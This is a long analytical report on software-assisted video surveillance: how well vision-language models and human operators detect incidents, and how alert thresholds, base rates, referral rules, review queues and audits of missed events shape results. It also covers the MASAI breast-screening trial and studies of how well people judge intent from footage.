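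Cavasin and colleagues make the stronger claim that the most reliable of their four models flagged relevant activity in more than 66% of crime videos while cutting review time by more than 85%. A video counted as flagged if the model answered "yes" for at least one frame, and the question already named the crime in that video's label. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore have scored 100%. Another of the models, InstructBLIP, scored 99%, but it also answered "yes" for 82% of the frames in which a manual check had found no visible sign of the crime.

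The 85% compares the model's processing time with the length of the footage. The footage for each type of crime averaged 156 minutes, and the model processed it in about 23, nearly seven times faster than playback. Nobody timed a person reviewing the flagged frames, so the figure doesn't measure staff hours saved. That saving could be large, but it would depend on how many flags people had to check and how long each check took.

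The more useful finding, shown in the table, is that the model flagged a quarter of the frames with visible criminal activity among the 5,909 that the researchers checked by hand. That may be enough, because a 30-second robbery supplies 30 frames and a single flag could bring it to a reviewer. The model also rarely flagged harmless footage. When the researchers asked about all 13 crimes in each of 50 ordinary videos, it flagged something in 1.5% of cases.

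Results like these depend heavily on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions, so no single figure describes vision-language models in general, just as none describes all human operators. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) tested three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on UCF-Crime. Hit rates ranged from under 1% to 98%, and one model's rate appears to have dropped from 75% to 10% when the instructions included worked examples.

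### Larger and newer models

All the models so far are small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware. Larger commercial models might do much better, but there are few tests of them on surveillance footage, and the two below both used models from the lighter, cheaper end of Google's range.

Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a 2025 model, on clips of one to three seconds. They first asked the model only whether clips from ShanghaiTech, a collection of camera footage from a university campus, showed anomalous human behaviour. It flagged between 1% and 18% of the abnormal clips, depending on the wording of the instructions and the length of the clip, and its flags were nearly always right. When the instructions listed the behaviours that counted as abnormal, the model flagged 53% of the abnormal clips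 at best, with about one flag in five wrong.

Some of those early misses may come from differing definitions of an anomaly. The ShanghaiTech dataset counts cycling on a pedestrian walkway as an anomaly, but a model with general knowledge of the world has no particular reason to flag a bicycle on a campus. The list of behaviours gave the model what an anomaly detector would have learned from weeks of local footage. Even with the list, the model missed nearly half of the abnormal clips. Its best combined score for precision and hit rate was 0.64 on ShanghaiTech and 0.48 on a second dataset, CHAD.

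A more recent test, by Junca and Junca, used Gemini 3.8 Flash, a 2026 model, on clips from thermal cameras. The footage is unlike ordinary CCTV, and the researchers work for the company developing the device. But unlike the other studies, theirs includes a long recording of ordinary life. They first used laboratory footage in which adults staged 15 types of fall. The model detected 69% of the falls by people whose footage the researchers had set aside for testing, and it raised no false alarms on 499 clips without a fall.

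The researchers then ran the system on a week of recordings from an occupied bedroom. Over 76 hours of ordinary living, the first-stage filter saved 395 clips, and the model classified none of them as a fall. Because 76 hours is only about three days, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 false alarms a day. The system also detected just four of the nine falls they staged in front of the camera.

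Many of the misses resulted from a one-sentence instruction that a person who goes out of view, including by dropping behind furniture, has not fallen. Without it, the model detected all nine visible falls in the bedroom, and its hit rate in the laboratory rose from 69% to 83%. It still raised no false alarms during ordinary living, but it mistook people deliberately lying down on the floor for people falling. The instruction worked much like a threshold, except that it had no scale from which anyone could have predicted its effect.

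These two studies suggest that newer models can raise very few false alarms, and that a model that is cautious about raising alarms may miss a lot. Neither study tested any of the largest models of 2026, so they don't establish how well those models would do on ordinary street cameras.

### The French Olympic trial

The most prominent field test of scanning software in Europe took place around the 2024 Paris Olympics. A French law of May 2023 allowed the authorities to test algorithmic video surveillance, in which software searches camera footage for events chosen in advance. The law also created an independent committee, the Comité d'évaluation, to assess the trial.

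*Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025) reviewed the software trial for the law committee of the French Senate. According to the Senate's summary of the review, the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, but all four users (the Paris police headquarters, the railway company SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes) praised the technology.

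Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's national human rights commission, gives a less favourable account in a French Human Rights League magazine. He writes that the security operation at the Games was widely judged a success, but that neither the parliamentarians nor the evaluation committee thought the software had contributed much to it.

The two accounts are compatible, because users can find a tool helpful even if it adds little to the security of an event with a very large police presence. A small contribution could mean that the software missed incidents, that few incidents occurred within its cameras' view, or that officers on the spot had already noticed them. To separate these explanations, evaluators would need to count the incidents that nobody flagged, which is as hard to do for software in the field as it is for operators.

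The system is still an experiment. A paper from the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, on the bill for the 2030 Winter Games discusses running the trial at the Games as well.

### Where software scans better than people

None of these tests measured operators on the same footage under control-room conditions, so their hit rates can't be compared directly with the 64% that people achieved on 16 monitors. The comparison has to be based on the kinds of things that machines and people miss.

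Coverage is the clearest advantage of software. Simple rules that detect movement or the crossing of a line need so little computing that they can run on every feed. Vision-language models need far more. At the speed Cavasin and colleagues measured, one copy of their set-up could answer a single question about nearly seven feeds in real time. The shopping centre would need about 44 copies to ask one question of all 300 cameras, and about 570 to ask separately about each of the 13 crimes.

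Operators can reduce the computing load by covering several crimes in one question and by using a lightweight filter to select footage for a more demanding model. Cavasin and colleagues cite a method called CPVAD that cut the number of queries on one collection from 146,449 to 5,340 by first dividing the videos at points where the content changed. Each of these savings reduces coverage, because the model never processes the rest of the footage. In practice, a system said to watch everything often runs a crude scanner on all the footage and a more capable one on a small part of it.

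Software is also more consistent than people. It has no vigilance decrement, and an incident on one camera does not distract it from another. But Junca and Junca found that Gemini still gave different answers to identical requests on 4% of clips, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A larger drawback is that software's weaknesses are consistent too. Two operators will tend to miss different things on different evenings, but a scanner that fails on dark footage will fail on every dark feed every night, and a thief could learn to rely on that.

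Machines do fairly well at detecting simple, visible events. The best model in the *VESSI* test flagged 87% of the videos of fights and 87% of those of robberies, but only 33% of those showing abuse and 23% of those showing shootings. A shooting can be over in a second, and a gun takes up few pixels. *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (2026) found a similar weakness in a different type of model, which struggled to identify shootings and arson in low-quality footage even when it could make five guesses. The model also often confused burglaries with other crimes, apparently because so many of the burglaries took place in the dark.

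Lack of detail can greatly reduce detection. When Junca and Junca reduced their thermal laboratory footage to 8 by 6 pixels, the hit rate for falls dropped to 34%. Few security cameras are nearly that coarse, but a person at the far end of a car park may occupy only a small patch of a much sharper picture. Operators can zoom in if the camera allows it and they have a reason to look there.

Occlusion, where something blocks the camera's view, is harder to compare. It was a common cause of disagreement when Cavasin and colleagues checked their models' answers by hand. In the bedroom study, 17 of the staged falls ended out of view, behind the bed or below the edge of the picture. With an earlier version of the instructions, the model identified most such falls correctly, so it could evidently infer something from a sudden disappearance. But it also classified most deliberate lie-downs as falls,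 so the developers replaced that version. A person at the screen would have the same difficulty but could telephone or wait to see whether anyone got up.

Scanners probably do worse in crowds, where figures are small and constantly occluded. The tests described here don't include separate results for crowds, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Junca and Junca provide more direct evidence on changed conditions. They also tested two conventional fall detectors that they had built from the laboratory footage. Both caught nearly every fall in the footage they had kept back for testing, and on those results either would have looked like a better purchase than Gemini. In the bedroom, one raised about 14 false alarms a day and the other about 24. Human operators also lose their local knowledge when they move to a new control room, but they would be very unlikely to report falls that often when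 nobody had fallen.

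## How the alert threshold decides what people see

One of the two fall detectors that Junca and Junca built raised about 14 false alarms a day in a single bedroom. At that rate, 200 cameras would produce about 2,800 a day. An organisation can reduce that number by raising the alert threshold, but reviewers will then also see fewer of the real incidents.

### One threshold, two kinds of error

Signal detection theory, the source of the d′ measure used earlier for operators, describes this trade-off. It can model the scores of harmless clips as a bell curve and the scores of real incidents as a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. The curves overlap because some harmless clips look alarming and some incidents look dull. The threshold is a single point on the scale, and clips from either curve can fall above it.

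Let d′ be the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and t the distance from the harmless peak up to the threshold, both in standard deviations (the usual unit for the width of a bell curve). Then

hit rate = Φ(d′ − t)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−t)

Here Φ reverses the earlier z conversion, turning a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. With t at 2.33, a detector with a d′ of 3.6 flags 1% of harmless clips and 90% of incidents. Raising t to 3.09 cuts those rates to 0.1% and 70%. Adjusting the threshold can lower one error rate only by raising the other. Both fall together only if a better detector or clearer footage moves the curves further apart.

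Real scores needn't form two equally wide curves. Incidents range from a brawl in daylight to a theft in the dark, so their scores may well spread more widely than those of empty corridors. If the incident curve is about 1.7 times as wide as the harmless one, a detector that catches 90% of incidents at a 1% false alarm rate still catches 80% at a 0.1% rate. The example below uses such a detector.

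### How rare incidents swamp the alerts

The share of alerts that are real depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. With h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate,

precision = (h × b) ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b))

The same relationship is easier to follow as odds:

real alerts ÷ false alarms = (h ÷ f) × (b ÷ (1 − b))

A hypothetical site has 200 cameras, and its software cuts the footage into 30-second clips. Each camera produces 2,880 clips a day, for a total of 576,000 across the site. Of these, 20 show a real incident, a base rate of 1 in 28,800. The table compares two thresholds for the same software, assuming each alert takes one minute to review.

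| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real incidents flagged, of 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Total alerts a day | About 5,778 | About 592 |
| Precision | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Review time a day | 96 hours | 10 hours |

At the lower threshold, the software is 90 times as likely to flag a real incident as it is to flag a harmless clip, yet only one alert in 321 is real. At the higher threshold, it is 800 times as likely, and one alert in 37 is real. The false-alarm rates in both cases are invented, and they are generous to the software. In the fight-detection test described earlier, even the model with the lowest false-alarm rate wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary videos. That rate would produce about 49,000 false alarms a day at this site.

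If a reviewer then confirms 80% of the real incidents they see and 5% of the false ones, staff at the higher threshold act on about 13 real incidents and 29 false ones a day, so most of the people they approach have done nothing. At the lower threshold, the same reviewer would confirm about 14 real incidents and 288 false ones. Lowering the threshold therefore gains between one and two confirmed incidents a day, but adds 86 hours of review and about 260 mistaken interventions. That might be justified if the incidents are bombs, but hardly if they are minor thefts.

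These calculations multiply the software's rates by the reviewer's, which is valid only if their errors are independent, meaning that the reviewer judges flagged clips as accurately as similar clips that the software doesn't flag. Their errors probably aren't independent. A harmless clip that the software flags at a strict threshold often resembles an incident, such as friends play-fighting, and may fool the reviewer for the same reason. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of these clips instead of 5%, staff act on 115 false cases instead of 29.

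The dependence may help with real incidents. The software is likely to flag the more blatant ones, so the reviewer might confirm 15 of the 16 it flags. But the four it misses will then tend to be subtle ones that a person would also have found hard.

### Choosing cases by who is likelier to be wrong

A fixed threshold on the machine's score ignores how well a person would do on the same case. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) proposed estimating the chance that a person gets each case wrong and subtracting the chance that the machine does. The machine decides the cases where this difference is largest, and people decide the rest. With fewer cases, people can spend more time on each, or several of them can look at the same one.

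The researchers tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes. Several doctors had graded each photograph independently, and the researchers treated a grade that doctors had agreed on after discussion as the correct answer. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5%. Letting the software decide every case reduced it to 4%, and what the researchers call optimal triage reduced it to about 3.5%. The software was better on average, but on about 5% of the photographs a doctor was less likely to be wrong.

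It is hard to know in advance which photographs those are. Raghu and colleagues trained two further networks to predict where the doctors and the software would go wrong, and sorting the cases by those predictions beat both doctors alone and software alone. Sorting by the actual errors did much better still, but nobody knows those when a new case arrives, so that result is only an upper bound. A simpler method, which needs no extra networks, gives people the cases where the software is least certain. These are the cases with the highest m × (1 − m), where m is the software's estimated probability of disease, and that value peaks when m is one half. This also helped, though less.

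Raghu and colleagues also considered organisations that regard a machine's mistake as worse than a person's. Even these organisations could automate part of the work, because the researchers could predict errors well enough to pick out 44% of the photographs on which the software made no mistakes.

That finding doesn't transfer easily to surveillance. At the invented site, software that never raised an alert would be wrong on only 20 clips in 576,000, an error rate of 0.0035%. It would be easy to find a large set of clips on which this software made no errors, but that would prove very little. Where incidents are this rare, a triage rule has to give a miss much more weight than a false alarm, or it will lead to no alerts at all. The rule also requires an estimate of how often people err on each kind of clip, and few control rooms have the several independent judgements of the same footage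 needed to make one.

### Referral that depends on workload

Reviewers are likely to make more mistakes when they have more to review. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, built a referral rule around this. Their software examines a batch of cases and works out p, the probability that each one is hostile. For every case it then compares two expected costs:

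cost if the machine decides = the smaller of p × (cost of a miss) and (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

cost if a person decides = cost of referral + p × (person's miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (person's false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm)

The person's two error rates depend on how many cases the software refers. For each possible number of referrals, the software selects the cases where referral reduces loss the most and calculates the total loss. It then uses the number with the lowest total.

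In an illustration, Kaza and colleagues assign a penalty of 12 to a miss, 8 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a referral. The table applies those penalties to two invented reviewers, whose error rates are the same for both kinds of case. One has a light workload and is wrong 10% of the time, and the other is overloaded and is wrong 30% of the time.

| Probability that the case is hostile | Cost if the machine decides | Cost of referral, light load | Cost of referral, heavy load |
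|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 0.4 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Only the 40% case is worth referring, and the benefit is much smaller when the reviewer is busy. Under the rule, the software would declare the 95% case hostile by itself. Most surveillance systems are meant to let the software dismiss clips but not declare anyone hostile, so the rule is useful mainly for deciding which low-scoring clips to leave out.

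With these costs, a control room would also have almost nothing to review. At the invented site, even a clip whose score is 1,000 times as common among incident clips as among harmless ones has only about a 3% chance of showing an incident, so the table's costs favour dismissing it. Staff who review such clips are in effect treating a miss as far worse than a needless minute of work. That is reasonable, but few organisations write down how much worse they consider a miss to be.

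Kaza and colleagues tested their rule on people who classified moving targets on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile, under time pressure. The rule did significantly better than a "blind" policy that used the general accuracy of the software and the people but ignored the data on individual targets. This supports choosing cases individually, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of adjusting for workload, since both policies modelled how people perform. The participants also had a rule for deciding which targets were hostile, so they didn't have to infer a pilot's intentions.

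Kaza and colleagues' model makes the independence assumption discussed above. They defend it by arguing that a person and a neural network extract different features even from the same picture. That may be true, but a badly lit picture can spoil both sets of features at once.

### Alerts as a queue

Daily totals hide the problem of timing. At the higher threshold, the invented site produces ten hours of review a day, so a single reviewer on duty around the clock would be busy 41% of the time. Under the simplest standard model of a queue, with alerts arriving at random and review times varying around an average of one minute, the average wait is

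wait = u ÷ (1 − u) minutes

where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. At 41%, an alert waits about 40 seconds. At 95%, it waits 19 minutes, by which time a robber has left. The lower threshold produces 5,778 minutes of work a day, while four reviewers on duty around the clock can supply only 5,760, so their backlog would grow without end.

Alerts also arrive unevenly. If a Saturday night brings two and a half times the average rate, the lone reviewer falls behind even at the higher threshold. To keep the workload steady, an organisation has to adjust the threshold as the volume of alerts changes. A clip that would reach a person on Tuesday afternoon might then not reach one on Saturday night.

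A reviewer who is behind can also hurry. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) models an operator who examines evidence that a drone collects from several regions. It borrows a psychological model in which a person gathers noisy evidence at a steady average rate. For someone with no initial leaning either way, the chance of a correct answer after time T is Φ(k√T), where k reflects how clear the evidence is. Someone who is right 84% of the time after 15 seconds would need a full minute to reach 98%. Meanwhile, everything else in the queue loses value, so the software suggests how long to spend on each item by weighing the gain in accuracy against the value lost through delay. The model assumes that looking longer keeps providing evidence, but a reviewer may learn everything a silent 30-second clip of a man standing still can show in one viewing.

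Reviewers also need an order in which to review the alerts. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies this problem in content moderation, where software sorts posts into categories and a reviewer learns a post's true category only by reading it. A simple rule is to start with the category in which delay does the most harm, but the predicted category can be wrong, and each post wrongly placed at the front delays all those behind it.

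They average the harm of delay over the posts each predicted category actually contains. For example, an hour's delay might do 10 units of harm for a genuine threat and 1 for an insult. If 30% of the posts labelled "threat" are threats and the rest are insults, an hour's delay to one of them does 3.7 units of harm on average. If 5% of the posts labelled "insult" are threats and the rest are insults, the average is 1.45. Posts labelled "threat" still come first, but the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. When the harm of waiting also grows over time, an old post labelled "insult" should move ahead of a new one labelled "threat" fairly soon.

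Lee and colleagues proved that a rule of this kind is the best possible when a queue is near capacity. They also point out that two classifiers with the same precision can cause quite different delays, depending on which mistakes they make. So a buyer who compares products only by accuracy may choose the one that leaves urgent cases waiting longer.

### Finding out what nobody saw

All these rules affect only the cases that reach a person. At the higher threshold, the software at the invented site withholds 575,408 clips a day, four of which show real incidents. Reviewers never see those four, however careful they are. The organisation's alert log doesn't include them either, so the organisation can use it to calculate precision but not the hit rate. If the supplier retrains the software only on alerts that reviewers have judged, the training data won't include the missed incidents, and the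 next version may miss similar ones.

An audit can estimate the misses. Staff review a random sample of unflagged clips and scale up what they find:

estimated misses = number of unflagged clips × (incidents found ÷ clips sampled)

The sample has to be random. Even a large number of confirmed alerts can't replace it, because the software selected them for their high scores.

The method works well when misses are fairly common, but it is very slow at the invented site. If staff audit 1,000 clips a day, which takes nearly 17 hours, they should expect to find a missed incident about once every 144 days. After a year and about 6,000 hours of work, they would probably have found two or three. Finding none on the first day would be almost uninformative. When a random sample of n items contains no incidents, a rough 95% upper limit on the true rate is 3 ÷ n, which here would allow for more than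 1,700 missed incidents a day.

An audit is more efficient if it samples some score ranges more heavily than others. In the example, two of the missed incidents are among the 5,186 clips between the two thresholds, and the other two are among the 570,222 clips below the lower threshold. A rule published by the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934 sets each group's share of the sample in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its items vary. Under this rule, about 9% of the audited clips would come from the higher-scoring band, which holds less than 1% of the unflagged clips. The auditors would estimate the misses in each band separately and add the estimates. They would then need about 40% fewer clips for the same precision. The audit would still be a lot of work, because half of the missed incidents scored so low that nothing distinguishes them from ordinary footage.

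Neyman's rule requires a rough idea of how the groups differ, which is what the auditors are trying to discover. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) offers a way to learn this during the audit. The method starts with the machine's estimate for everything and corrects it by the average gap between human and machine answers in a sample. As the human answers come in, the auditors direct the next checks to where another human answer should reduce the error most.

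In a simulation, Ye and colleagues needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers than if they had spread the checks evenly, but in a real survey the reduction was at most 4.5%. They were estimating averages for survey questions, not counting rare events. They also warn that people's answers are noisy. So an auditor who overlooks a fifth of incidents will make the software seem better than it is.

Organisations can also learn about misses from outside reports. For example, when a shop owner reports a theft, staff can check whether the software flagged it. These reports take little effort to collect and concern incidents that mattered to someone. But they are not a random sample, and people don't report crimes they don't recognise, such as a pickpocketing they mistake for a lost purse.

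### A measured case from breast screening

The best test of using a machine's score to divide work comes from medicine. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups when they attended routine breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

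The radiologists could see the scores. On examinations that scored 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the images without the marks. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain that they wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, making them look harder at high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

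Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported that, across all the women, radiologists in the software group made 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. They found 338 cancers, against 262 in the control group. The groups were almost the same size, so this was an increase of 29%, with a margin of error from 9% to 51%. False positives, women called back for further tests who did not have cancer, were nearly equal at 772 and 765.

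Triage only removed second readings, and removing a reading can't by itself reveal more cancers. The additional detections presumably came from the scores and marks that the radiologists saw. The trial introduced triage together with these scores and marks, so it can't show how well triage would have worked alone.

Lång and colleagues broke down the results by score for the first 40,000 or so women in the software group:

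| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |

On these figures, if a surveillance-style threshold had shown people only the examinations that scored 10, they would have found 208 of the 244 cancers with 7% of the work. If it had shown them everything that scored 8 or higher, they would have missed only six cancers, with less than a quarter of the work. The researchers know about those six because a radiologist read every examination. The true number may be higher, since the radiologists knew that these examinations had low scores and may have looked less hard.

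The cancers that nobody found at screening are therefore important. Some come to light before the next appointment, often because the woman notices a lump, and doctors call these interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined the same software in a separate, retrospective study. The version used in the Swedish trial gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening detected, but to only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged. Anyone who judged the upgrade only by cancers that radiologists had already found would have seen a clear improvement.

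Some tumours are invisible or absent at the time of screening, so a low score for an interval cancer is not always a mistake by the software. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the screening X-rays of 119 women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37.

The trial's main purpose was to compare interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that, after two years of follow-up, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. That whole range is below 1.2, the limit the researchers had set beforehand, so the result supports the claim that cutting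 readings by 44% did no serious harm. It doesn't establish that the software reduced interval cancers. Lund University's press release, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the counts it gives are 82 and 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity, the medical name for the hit rate, was significantly higher in the software group, at 80.5% (338 of 420 known cancers), than in the control group, at 73.8% (262 of 355). Most of that difference comes from additional cancers found at screening, not from fewer interval cancers. The women were assigned at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of tumours, and the control group probably had about 65 more that were not discovered. Some of the additional cancers found in the software group may be dangerous tumours caught early, and others may be tumours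 that would never have caused trouble. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the mildest kind of pre-invasive cancer, which is somewhat reassuring.

MASAI is good evidence that a machine's score can direct human attention efficiently, but a control room differs from the trial in several ways. A person looked at every examination in MASAI, whereas surveillance software withholds nearly everything from its operators. Cancer was also more than a hundred times as common among the women in the trial as incidents are among the clips at the invented site. And the radiologists kept considerable independence. They were told to call back the women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously false, yet they called back only 39% of those women.

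The trial could measure all this because cancer is a physical condition that tests can confirm. A biopsy shows whether a woman who was called back has it, and national health records eventually show many of the cases that screening missed. A control room can similarly confirm a theft by a stocktake, or a fire by finding a burnt-out bin. But if the man at the jeweller's door was planning a robbery and lost his nerve, no later test will show it, so nobody can check whether the software's score or the reviewer's verdict was right.

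## How well people judge intent from behaviour

Nobody can confirm what a man at a jeweller's door had in mind, so researchers who test how well people judge intent use substitute tasks with answers they can check. Some stop a video just before a crime and ask viewers what happens next. Others ask viewers to spot a person with a hidden gun, or to say who is lying. These tasks differ a lot in difficulty, and only some come close to judging intent, so people who do well on one may do badly on another.

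### What separates one purpose from another

A movement is evidence of a purpose only if people with that purpose make it more often than other people do. As with alerts, the ratio of the two rates determines how far the odds that someone has that purpose should shift.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who linger at a jeweller's door is planning a robbery, and that half of the robbers glance repeatedly at the guard, compared with a tenth of everyone else. An observer who sees someone glancing this way should raise the odds that they are planning a robbery fivefold, but only to about 1 in 200, so the person is still almost certainly harmless.

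Other kinds of evidence can change the odds much more. One is the man's history, if the guard recognises him as the jeweller's brother or as someone the centre banned last month for theft. The setting also matters, because waiting at a shop door is odder at three in the morning than at three in the afternoon. So does the sequence of events, such as whether he kissed a woman before she went in, or left each time the guard approached and came back afterwards. An overheard phone call can settle the matter. The guard can also ask who he is waiting for and check whether that person is in the shop.

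A silent twenty-second clip shows the setting and only part of the sequence of events. The reviewer has to get everything else from outside the clip.

### Predicting a crime from the seconds before it

People can nevertheless judge intent to some extent from the footage alone. In *What happens next?* (2004), Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues showed 100 British CCTV scenes to 50 professional observers and 50 people without such experience. Eighteen of the scenes led to fights or vandalism, 18 looked similar but led to no crime, and 64 were ordinary. Viewers rated what would happen next on a six-point scale. Both groups could distinguish the scenes that led to crime from the ordinary ones and from the lookalikes, and gestures and body position were particularly useful clues.

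The professionals did no better than the novices. However, most of the professionals were men, and a second experiment left open the possibility that women are better at this task, so a sex difference may have hidden some benefit of experience.

Crundall and Eyre-Jackson, in *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour*, suspected that Troscianko and colleagues had masked any advantage of experience by leaving the last frame of each scene on the screen for five seconds. If experience teaches people to look at the right place at the right moment, a frozen frame removes that advantage, because it gives novices time to find what experts have already seen. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson therefore froze the last frame for half of their participants and cut to a black screen for the others.

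In one study, 30 police officers and 30 members of the public watched ten clips from Nottingham that stopped just before an assault, a theft or criminal damage, and ten matched clips in which no crime followed. Overall, participants correctly identified 73% of the crime clips and 65% of the harmless ones. The officers caught more of the crimes than the public did, but they were also more inclined to say "crime" whether or not one followed. Once the researchers separated that inclination from the ability to tell the clips apart, the officers had at most a slight advantage, which appeared only when the screen went black and for which the evidence was marginal.

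If the advantage is real, it matters more to an operator watching live than to a reviewer, who can pause and replay. The officers' readiness to predict a crime matters to both. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suggest that officers may be readier to do so because they see more crimes than other people do, or because they have learned at work that a false alarm is less serious than a miss.

These error rates would be a serious problem in a control room. At its higher threshold, the invented site described earlier sends reviewers 592 alerts a day, of which 16 are real. Reviewers who performed like the Nottingham participants would confirm about 12 of the 16, along with about 200 of the 576 false alarms. In practice, reviewers would presumably confirm fewer alerts once they learned how rare incidents were, but they would then dismiss more of the real ones too.

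The clips may also make human judgement look better than it is. They ended immediately before the crime, and in one of them a man had already drawn back his arm to throw a punch, so a viewer who predicted the punch was recognising an action that had begun. Nobody in these experiments attempted the different task of judging what the man at the door will do in half an hour. Participants also saw each clip by itself, so the scores don't account for incidents that operators miss because they are looking elsewhere.

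### Spotting what someone is hiding

People do worse when the person on the screen is trying to look ordinary. Adiarte, Carbon and colleagues (2025), in *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*, searched for experiments in which police officers or security staff tried to identify imminent threats from moving images. They found four eligible studies among 14,812 records and describe the results as mostly near chance, with trained staff doing little better than anyone else.

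Three of the four studies concerned hidden objects. In three experiments published in 2017, Sweet, Meissner and Atkinson showed police officers and students staged videos of people with a concealed handgun or an unstable device in a backpack. Participants did slightly better than chance in the first two experiments. In the third, they had to say which of two people was carrying the device, and they were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In a later study by Sweet and other colleagues, officers were worse than students at telling who was hiding a handkerchief.

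The third of these studies compared eight CCTV operators with eight other people and found no significant difference in how well they detected a concealed firearm. With groups that small, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

A hidden object is an imperfect stand-in for intent. An off-duty police officer may carry a concealed gun without meaning any harm, and a hidden handkerchief is no threat. Carrying something may also barely change how a person walks, whereas people about to fight usually square up to each other first. This difference is probably the main reason viewers did so much better with the street scenes.

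In Crundall and Eyre-Jackson's experiment, the fourth study in the review, a follow-up question asked participants to assume that a crime was coming and choose the most likely type from four options. Police scored 55.7% and the public 49.6%, a statistically significant difference, and both groups did far better than the 25% expected from random guessing. Adiarte and colleagues cite these scores as if they measured how well people recognised criminal intent, but they don't show whether participants could tell that a crime was coming.

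| Study | Question | Trained observers | Other people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troscianko and colleagues | Will a crime follow, or is this a lookalike? | 69.5% | 72% | 50% |
| Grant and Williams (2011) | Will a crime follow? | 55.5% | 46.5% | 50% |
| Crundall and Eyre-Jackson | Which of four crimes will follow? | 55.7% | 49.6% | 25% |
| Sweet, Meissner and Atkinson | Which of two people has the device? | 50%, groups combined | 50%, groups combined | 50% |

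The table includes a study by Grant and Williams, who tested 12 operators and 12 other people on 24 clips and found no significant difference between the groups. This study and the one by Troscianko and colleagues seem to fit the subject of Adiarte and colleagues' review, but neither is among the four studies it includes. The evidence is thin, though slightly less so than the review implies. Adiarte and colleagues also mention a more encouraging result from outside those four studies, in which criminal investigators recognised thieves before the thieves had stolen anything.

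### Why agreement is not accuracy

Experience seems to make operators more alike in how they watch and judge a scene. Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (2013), in *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, asked 11 operators from Manchester's control room and 33 students to watch clips from ten of the city's cameras. The viewers pushed a joystick further forward the more suspicious the scene seemed. On average the two groups found the clips equally suspicious, but at any moment the operators' ratings were closer together than the students'. The operators also tended to look at the same part of the picture as one another.

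The operators' agreement does not show that they had learned to recognise trouble, though they may have. Howard and colleagues point out that no rating in their experiment was objectively correct. The researchers did not know, for example, whether someone loitering in a car park at night was a thief or had lost his keys. The operators worked in the same room and already knew the streets, so they could have agreed because they shared useful knowledge, a workplace habit or a prejudice, such as distrust of people in hooded tops.

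Disagreement is more informative, because two people who give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be right. For a pair of reviewers,

highest possible average accuracy = 1 − (share of cases on which they disagree ÷ 2)

If two reviewers disagree on 40% of alerts, their average accuracy can't exceed 80%. If they never disagree, it could be anything from 0% to 100%. An organisation can therefore use agreement tests to show that its reviewers are unreliable, but not that they are right.

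Eye-tracking studies have the same limitation. In *Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze of expert and novice*, Peng, Burling and colleagues (2024) recorded where 11 CCTV operators and ten novices looked during 36 clips. A quarter of the clips stopped just before violence began. The others showed confrontations, play or ordinary behaviour in matching places. Each operator had spent roughly 10,000 hours watching CCTV, but only four had any formal training in recognising suspicious behaviour.

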